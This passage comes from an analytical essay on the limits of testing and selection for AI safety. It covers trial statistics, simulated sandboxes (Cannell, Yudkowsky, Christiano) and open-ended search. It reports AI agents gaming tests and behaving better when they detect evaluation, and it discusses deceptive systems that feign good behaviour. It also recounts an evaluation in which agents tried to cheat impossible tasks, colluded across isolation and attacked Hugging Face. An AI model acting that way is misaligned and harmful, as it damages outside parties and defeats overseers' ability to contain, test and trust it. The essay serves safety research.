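A failure that doesn't end the trials may still be too rare to show up in them. If a design fails with probability p at each use, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean trials the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

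If a single failure is unacceptable, the firm needs far more trials. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in a billion uses is below 1%, it has to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 billion. That takes 300 billion trials without a failure, so the firm would have to use the toaster about 300 times as much in testing as its customers ever will.

Engineers have the same problem with software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Even if 10,000 copies of a system that just met this requirement ran at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

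Repairing each fault as it appears, which is closer to what selection does, doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs one by one. In one program, each new bug took about four times as long to find as the one before it. At ten inputs a second, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The trend may not hold that far, but selection will slow down in the same way whenever it removes the common faults first.

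The bound of 3/n also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one AI model. If 10,000 trials fall into 100 groups whose members always succeed or fail together, the firm has the equivalent of only 100 trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. The trials must also match the conditions of use. Ten thousand trials without a failure at 120 volts provide very little evidence about how a toaster will perform at 230 volts. Similarly, some AI models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

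Selection can make a design look safer than it is. Imagine that a firm has 1,000 designs, and each fails on average 5 times in 10,000 uses. About 7 of them will get through 10,000 trials without a failure by luck. If the firm keeps only designs with clean records, it will keep those 7, which are no safer than the rest. It can catch this mistake by running another 10,000 trials on each survivor, which will produce about 5 failures per design.

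Engineers don't rely on trials alone. An engineer who understands how a fuse works can trust it without toasting 300 billion slices of bread to test it. But she can reason this way only about dangers she has identified, and selection was supposed to catch dangers that nobody had thought of.

### Moving the trials into a simulation

Designers could let candidates destroy a simulated world instead of the real one. To be useful, the simulation must contain people or convincing stand-ins, give candidates a way and a reason to harm them, and lead candidates to behave as they would outside. These requirements conflict with safety, because a capable system may notice if the dangerous option is fake, but an option that really works would make the trial unsafe.

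Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *AGI Ruin*. Developers can't train a system by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it where bad behaviour would do no harm. But a system powerful enough to be very useful will work in conditions where bad behaviour could be lethal. Its good behaviour therefore has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones.

Yudkowsky expects this to fail, partly because the system may not face the most important choice until it is in dangerous conditions. It can't really choose whether to overpower its developers until it is able to. The developers could build an "echo" of that choice in a toy world, but he thinks training against the echo would produce local patches that almost certainly break in a much more intelligent system.

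Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a large jump, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. This helps if developers can see mistakes at one level of intelligence before the system reaches the next. It helps less with actions that a system can't partly carry out. For example, an attempt to overpower the developers might be hopeless at one level and promising a little later. Yudkowsky's near-certainty still seems unjustified. The evidence from Kutasov and colleagues and from Lindsey on how far training carries over is mixed, and none of it comes from a system that could have defeated its developers.

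### Cannell's simulated worlds

Jacob Cannell makes the most ambitious case for simulation in a 2022 essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* ("LOVE in a simbox"). Cannell points out that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and argues that testing powerful AI outside simulation would be reckless.

In Cannell's plan, agents grow up in simulated worlds that have little technology, or magic in its place, and they have no concept of a computer or a simulation. They cooperate and compete until one of them becomes powerful enough to decide what happens to everyone. The winner can then give up its own life to revive all the others and give them lasting power, or it can keep permanent power at their expense. Human judges score the agents' behaviour, but the scores never go back into the simulation, so the agents can't learn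 to please the judges. Agents who lost could also examine several finished worlds and choose which one to live in.

This plan addresses both main problems with simulation, because it includes the dangerous choice and tries to keep the agents from recognising it as a test. The judges might also notice faults that nobody had listed. If the winner chose generously in 1,000 independent worlds, the rate of selfish choices would probably be below 0.3%. A 0.3% risk is high for a decision about everyone's future, but the result would still be much better evidence than anyone has now.

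Cannell acknowledges that agents who knew they were in a simulation could spoil the test. So could agents who believed that a god would reward them for being kind, since they would have a selfish reason to behave well. The designers would therefore have to invent cultures without such beliefs, although Cannell notes that human societies have developed them repeatedly. The difficulty ends up in designing the world, as the essay's section heading "World design is what matters" suggests. The simulation includes the final choice because Cannell thought of it, and a danger that no designer had imagined might never arise there.

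The plan also doesn't fit the way companies build AI today. Cannell warned against giving untested systems humanity's accumulated knowledge, but developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes discussions of simulated tests. Cannell's method also tests a general design for a mind more than any individual agent. The agent people eventually used would have learned from a different world and might turn out differently.

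### Creativity against control

Chvykov welcomes selection's ability to find designs unlike anything people would have planned. But the harder a design is to foresee, the harder it is to rule out before anyone tries it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between creativity and control in *open-ended search*, which, much like evolution, keeps producing new things without aiming at one fixed result.

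Someone who runs such a search influences its results only indirectly. She wants certain things, including safety, and builds in a pressure that she hopes will lead to them, such as a requirement to survive and reproduce. The agents that evolve may develop their own desires, which can differ from both what she wants and what the pressure rewards. Ecoffet and colleagues compare her to someone who regulates an economy, because she sets the incentives and conditions but doesn't design the products.

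They see evidence for both optimism and pessimism in biology. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and a breeding experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant for. A breeder can choose not to breed from a fox that bites, but nobody could undo the release of the toads.

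Of the problems Ecoffet and colleagues pose, the most relevant to failures that can't be undone is *selective discovery*, which means finding good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a first test, they suggest running a search for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. In a harder version, the search is given a list of wanted and unwanted kinds of result, and must produce the wanted kinds without discovering the unwanted ones.

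A solution would let selection avoid a fault that no candidate had yet shown, which would undermine the argument's first premise. But the search would have to predict which untried candidates were dangerous. In these tests, somebody has already listed the results that count as dangerous, and a forgotten criterion would be missing from that list.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints may stop working as an open-ended system changes, so people have to keep updating them. If a failure would be irreversible, they have to make the right update before it happens.

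### The break-in at Hugging Face

A simulation or sandbox protects people only if failures stay inside it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and many agents given them looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had no part in the evaluation.

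The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. METR cautions that its records missed a small part of the activity and that it relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the rest. These limits make the details less certain, but the agents definitely got out.

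OpenAI's evaluation depended on an assumption about what the agents could reach, just as the toaster trial depended on one about voltage. Leaks in training environments can give an agent the answer to a task, but here the agents got through the boundary that was supposed to make failure harmless. Testing can't fully establish that such a boundary is secure, because a more capable system may find a way through that earlier ones missed. The 1,200 agents also exchanged messages, so they can't be counted as independent trials.

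People could recover from this failure. But a sandbox meant to contain an irreversible failure would have to work the first time a system seriously tried to escape.

### Do milder failures give enough warning?

The defenders' best hope is that lesser failures will come first and that people will learn from them what to select against. Christiano accepts that people must succeed on the first critical try, but not that they can't learn from earlier failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses these two claims. He also considers animal breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. He would expect humans bred for friendliness to be friendly across the range of situations people now face, and he thinks the breeding might stop working only at abilities far beyond those of current humans.

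Yudkowsky had already objected that many problems won't appear until systems are dangerous. His example is a system that deliberately behaves well to deceive its developers. If deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, roughly half of the others will first appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in weaker systems and, if they solve it, can then study the remaining problems.

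OpenAI's experience gives some support to each side. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes two earlier incidents. In May, agents communicated with each other in unexpected ways, and in early July, agents compromised a shared software system and caused an outage. These warnings didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. But after the attack, OpenAI built its test for agents that go beyond their authorised targets, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI seems to have learned more from the larger failure than from the smaller ones.

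Christiano writes that people can build more powerful systems without first solving the problem, and he thinks this makes the task much harder for institutions than for scientists. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

A warning is most useful if somebody finds out what caused the failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Without such an investigation, a developer may select against the warning sign and leave the danger in place.

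Suppose that 1 design in 100 can fail catastrophically, and that 90% of these dangerous designs also show a milder fault, as do 10% of the safe ones. Using the milder fault as a warning sign and discarding every design that shows it reduces the dangerous share from 1% to about 0.11%, without a catastrophe having to occur. But repeating the same test won't reduce the share further if the remaining dangerous designs never show the milder fault.
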